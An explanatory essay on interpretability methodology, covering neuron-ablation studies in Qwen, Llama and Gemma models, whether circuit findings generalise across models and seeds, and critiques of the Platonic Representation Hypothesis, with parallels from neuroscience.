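In a 2026 essay, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that many individual neurons are already understandable without a transcoder. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes its most vivid example. Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Solving the riddle requires identifying first the hero, Simba, and then the villain, Scar.

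Goodfire used an attribution graph to select 18 neurons connected with the film. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. The model seemed to have completed the first step and missed the second. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

The experiment shows that removing these 18 neurons changes the answer to this riddle. As with Leborgne's large lesion, it does not show how much of the damage was needed. Four of the neurons might have been enough, or a different set might have had the same effect. According to Yavuz, who set out to answer such questions in smaller models, the public essay did not explain how Goodfire chose the size of the group or exactly how it removed the neurons.

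### A group that passed the usual checks

In the first of two studies, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal reduced the model's preference for the right answer. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so Yavuz could test them all.

Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the preference by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, setting the same 12 to zero reduced the preference by 24%. By the standards of the Lion King demonstration, these neurons appeared to matter for knowing capitals.

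Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals, instead of setting it to zero. If the neurons carried information about Paris, values from a question about Stockholm should have weakened the preference, but it hardly changed. The neurons' activity was nearly the same on every question, so setting it to zero had removed a constant signal that the model needed regardless of the question.

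A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than most. The effect also transferred well to new questions, but this was misleading because it happened only because the neurons did the same thing on every question. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. They add that a model's ability to compensate for a missing component varies between inputs, so the same ablation may look harmless on one prompt and damaging on another.

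### How many neurons were needed

The second study tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on two-step questions like the Lion King riddle, including "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" Yavuz wrote 20 questions and kept those that each model answered correctly with a clear enough preference. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model answered only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Goodfire had instead removed neurons.

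In the table, an answer "flips" when the model comes to rank the intermediate name (Simba) above the correct one (Scar). The last two rows give the typical fall in the correct name's lead over the intermediate name. A value of 1 means that the lead disappears, and anything higher means that the answer flips.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
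| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped by either of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Effect on the question used to select the neurons | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect on other two-step questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Flipping the answer rarely required the full group of neurons, and for some questions a single neuron was enough. In many cases two separate subsets could each flip the answer, so neither was indispensable. Two such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model initially had a weak preference for the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data and treats this result as exploratory. It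 is plausible, though, because a small change is enough to flip an answer that the model only weakly prefers.

The neurons worked almost equally well on rephrasings of the same question, in that the subsets with the largest effects on one wording also had the largest effects on another. They had little effect on other two-step questions, partly because Yavuz selected them separately for each question. But neurons that represent *The Lion King* also should not affect a question about the Eiffel Tower. The weak transfer therefore counts against the idea that these neurons carry out two-step recall in general, but not against calling them "Lion King" neurons. To test that label, researchers would need to ask many different questions about the film.

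When Yavuz gave the neurons activity from a different two-step question, with a different intermediate name, the preference for the right answer still typically fell by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the right answer, not from supplying "Simba".

The results were similar in three families of models, but all three models were less than a tenth of the size of Goodfire's. Yavuz did not test the original 18 neurons and does not claim to refute the demonstration. The sample of questions is also small. Even if the 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B were a random sample, ten flips would be compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 98%. They were not random, because Yavuz wrote them and kept only those the model could answer. The selection method also favoured neurons with a strong effect on their own, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

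## Whether the division of labour fits machine learning models

Research on induction heads and modular addition followed roughly the order that Becker recommends for neuroscience. Researchers first explained a few networks in detail, and others then checked how widely the explanations held. There are reasons to doubt that all research on trained networks should work this way. Someone who needs to understand one widely used model may not care about any other. Software might eventually analyse every new model from scratch, which would leave little need to generalise. It is also unclear what population the existing models represent, so even a study of many models may not support a general conclusion.

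### Turning intuitions into tests

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should use striking examples to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses. They complain that researchers too often assume that a method reveals something real about a network and that the chosen examples are typical. In 2017, for example, Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest later removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

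Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis too vague to refute, that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how networks function. A researcher could predict that such neurons exist, but finding them would not show that the network needs them. A better prediction is that removing them lowers accuracy. An even better one is that removing neurons that respond to curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The researcher should also state a rival hypothesis, such as that the network represents curves by patterns spread over many neurons, in which case removing such a pattern should lower accuracy more.

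They regard proof that something exists as weak evidence unless there were strong reasons to think it didn't, as there would be for a talking dog.

A researcher can run all these tests on one network, so under this advice a single case can do more than suggest hypotheses. Researchers need more networks when the claim is about what networks have to learn, because removing a neuron shows only how a network performs without something it learned to use. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective neurons at all by training new networks with a penalty on neurons that responded more to some classes of image than to others. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

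Hu and colleagues add that the work need not follow a fixed order. They recommend treating the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis too. Comparing models may show that researchers described the first model in the wrong terms, so the comparison can correct the original case study as well as test how far it applies.

### How networks differ from brains as research subjects

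*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why trained networks are unusually easy to experiment on. The first is complete access. Anyone with a network's weights can inspect every connection and record every neuron, whereas researchers waited almost forty years for a scan showing what H.M.'s surgeon had removed. As He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out, outsiders lose this advantage when a company only lets them send a model inputs and receive its answers.

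Researchers can also repeat experiments on networks almost exactly. A neuron in a brain may respond differently each time a researcher repeats an experiment, so neuroscientists average over many trials. A network's internal activity on a given prompt is mostly the same every time, so one measurement is enough to find the effect of an ablation on that prompt. Researchers can add randomness when they want it.

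Researchers can copy a network exactly, damage one copy and leave the other intact. They can also reverse any damage by reloading the original weights, whereas nobody could restore H.M.'s hippocampus and then remove only the cortex around it. But a thousand copies of one network are still one model instance, and studying them does not show what another training run would produce.

Small networks take little compute to retrain, so researchers can train new ones whenever they need them. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on a single task, changing only the seed. The largest language models are so expensive to train that a company usually trains each one once. Researchers have nearly perfect control over that one model, but no way to see how much the outcome of its training could have varied.

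He et al. suggest that learning may depend more on local signals in the brain than in artificial networks, and that this could encourage brain regions to specialise. If so, it may be harder to assign a function to one part of an artificial network than to one part of a brain.

### When only one model matters

If millions of people use the same model, an explanation of that model is valuable even if it applies to no other. Every copy has the same weights, so the explanation covers all of them. Trott accepts that researchers who want only to describe one model need not worry about whether their findings apply to others. They would still have to show that their findings hold across prompts.

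He replies that most researchers in the field do want general findings, and that the work would be much more manageable if they existed. He quotes a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues on why the universality hypothesis matters. If it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could build a "periodic table" of features and look them up in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, where some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others afresh.

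Companies keep replacing their models, so a detailed explanation of one model may be out of date soon after researchers finish it, unless parts of it also apply to the successor. Even someone who cares only about the model now in use has a practical reason to find out which parts will still apply.

### Analysing every model automatically

Automation could make this less of a problem. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if circuits are completely different in every model, it makes little sense to spend a lot of time studying their details by hand. Researchers would do better to develop automated methods that they can apply to each new model. With fast and reliable software, they could check whether a circuit from last year's model was still there instead of guessing.

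Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of generality. The software would describe many models, but researchers would have to explain why some were alike and others were not. He also considers such a theory a sign of progress in itself, because researchers would then have an account of what makes two models similar.

A more practical difficulty is the number of possible experiments. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes theoretical results showing that the number of interventions needed for a complete account of a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but a group of 300 has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the worst case, the problem remains even for an approximate account. Real networks may be easier than the worst case, but software would have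 to take shortcuts, which could give wrong results.

Researchers therefore need to check the software on many models before they trust it on a new one. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many of these methods produced nearly the same map when they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of a program that simply finds edges. Applying such a method to every model would have produced thousands of convincing pictures that revealed little about the models. Researchers who automate the analysis have less need to generalise about circuits, but they have to assume that a method tested on some models also works on others.

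### What population the available models represent

Trott argues that researchers cannot yet say which language models a sample represents, as a pollster can for voters, because nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be. Models differ in architecture, training data and starting weights, and it is unclear which differences matter for a given circuit. The available models also exist because they suited some company or research project, so they are a poor guide to the models that someone could have trained. Most come without versions trained from other random seeds or snapshots saved during training.

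Cognitive scientists face a milder version of this problem. They have long relied on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, but they at least know that the population of interest is humanity.

Trott answers that a question can be important even if it is hard to study. Researchers can start with a population they can define, such as all the networks that one training recipe would produce with different seeds. He used this approach for previous-token heads and describes it as a minimum test, because findings that did not hold even across seeds would be unlikely to generalize further. Pythia and OLMo 2, another family of open models, already make some of this work possible.

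In the long run he hopes for something like a family tree of models, from which researchers could predict which pairs share a mechanism and in what respect. They could then test those predictions on new models without a random sample of all models. Caramazza generalised from patients in a similar way, relying on a theory of what people have in common.

### Why ten agreeing models may count for fewer

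Suppose that a circuit appears in ten models from different companies. If the models were independent draws from a population, up to 26% of that population could still lack the circuit, at 95% confidence. But companies train on much of the same internet text and use similar architectures, and some train their models partly on other models' outputs. Any of these could explain why the ten models share the circuit.

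In an extreme case, the ten models come from two families whose members always give the same result. The researcher then has only two independent observations, and up to 78% of families could lack the circuit.

Usually the dependence is only partial. If the results from any two models have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent models that would estimate an average equally well:

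effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between models (r) | What 10 models are worth | What 1,000 models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between similar models sharply limits the gain from adding more of them. Researchers can't estimate that correlation from ten models that all agree, because the results do not vary. A model with a different architecture or different training data would be a stronger test than another ten of the same kind.

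Whether shared training data is a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is about transformers trained on internet text, the shared data is part of what defines the population. It becomes a problem when someone concludes from ten similar transformers that any system that learns language will have the same circuit.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence that architecture alone makes networks look alike. It compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made the models less alike. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The two scores are not enough to show this,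 because training could remove one kind of similarity while creating another. The paper itself reports almost no similarity where the models first take in text, and more in later layers.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for similar neurons across five instances of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one instance, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

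With nearly 100,000 neurons to choose from, the best match may be fairly good by chance. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while acknowledging that no threshold is correct in principle. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. That is just over 1%, as it was for a Pythia model, compared with about 4% for the smaller GPT-2. The instances compared shared an architecture and training data, so the proportion would probably be lower between models that differed more.

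The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, others to text after a comma, and others to medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 instances and found that more than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

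Two networks can represent the same information with different combinations of neurons, so these results do not mean that the instances were 99% different. Gurnee and colleagues took the low figure as further evidence that single neurons are usually the wrong unit of analysis. They found much more agreement in how neurons affected the output. In all five instances, neurons that make a particular set of words more likely became common after the middle layers, and neurons that make such words less likely outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

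*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found a similar mixture in four seeds of a small language model. The researchers studied the first seed closely and then compared the others with it. Maps of how the models responded to tokens had very similar overall shapes, including a projection the researchers called the spacing fin. As the fin developed, some tokens broke away from the main body of the map in two of the seeds, but not in the other two. The researchers could not explain this difference because they had not examined the other three seeds as thoroughly as the first.

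### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes this as convergence towards an ideal representation of the statistical structure of the world. Models should approach it even if they have different architectures, or if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues supported the hypothesis by showing that more capable models placed the same items close together. Trott notes that if the hypothesis is correct, larger models may also converge on similar mechanisms. A careful study of one large model would then reveal more about other large models.

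Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when the representations being compared have nothing in common. CKA scores for unrelated data increase as networks get wider, which is a reason to be cautious about the high score for untrained models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

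Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems using 1,024 images with captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found the highest similarity between any two layers. They then shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole search many times. Only similarity above the level that 95% of the shuffled results stayed below counted:

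calibrated score = (observed score − that level) / (1 − that level)

Anything below that level scored zero. The table shows how strongly each measure of similarity correlated with the language model's capability, before and after the correction.

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Overall pattern of similarities between items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions of all items after rotating one set to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
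| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Models therefore became more similar in which items they placed close together, but there was little evidence that the overall arrangement of items converged. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only these local relationships converge. They compared 204 pairs of models, but the models came from three families of language models and five of vision models, so the pairs provide far fewer than 204 independent tests.

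The weaker hypothesis is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the highest score over all layers can itself make overall convergence disappear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. One records which items are near each other, while another also depends on the exact distances between them.

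Even clear convergence between models would not show that they use the same mechanisms. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, similarity was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed, and was concentrated in the layers that process the input before the model reaches a decision. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends studying how a network uses its representations in a task. To support a claim about a circuit, researchers would need ablations in each model as well as a similarity score.

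### Different circuits with the same output

Neuroscientists have studied the opposite possibility, that individuals behave alike for different internal reasons. The pyloric network is a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the gut of crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this network, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. Very different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

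An average can be misleading when different combinations of connection strengths can make a circuit work. Suppose a circuit works only when the product of its two connection strengths is 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Both circuits work, but a circuit with the average strengths, 2.5 and 2.5, has a product of 6.25 and does not work. To learn how this circuit works, a researcher has to study the animals individually, but has to study more than one, because a single animal would suggest that its particular strengths are required.

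The simulations showed that different circuits can produce the same rhythm, but not how much real animals vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is suitable for answering that question. Animals do not pick their circuits' settings at random, and development might produce only a few of the combinations that work. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, studied the question experimentally by testing how far connections between neurons can make up for differences in the neurons themselves.

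Some modellers now guard against this problem by studying many versions of the circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses 100 models with different settings but similar output, so that its results do not depend on one arbitrary choice of settings.

Training may also favour some solutions so strongly that most seeds lead to them, even if many others would work equally well. Researchers can test this by retraining the network from different seeds, as they did for modular addition. They cannot test it for a large commercial model without further training runs, and other companies' models are only a partial substitute because they differ in more than the seed.
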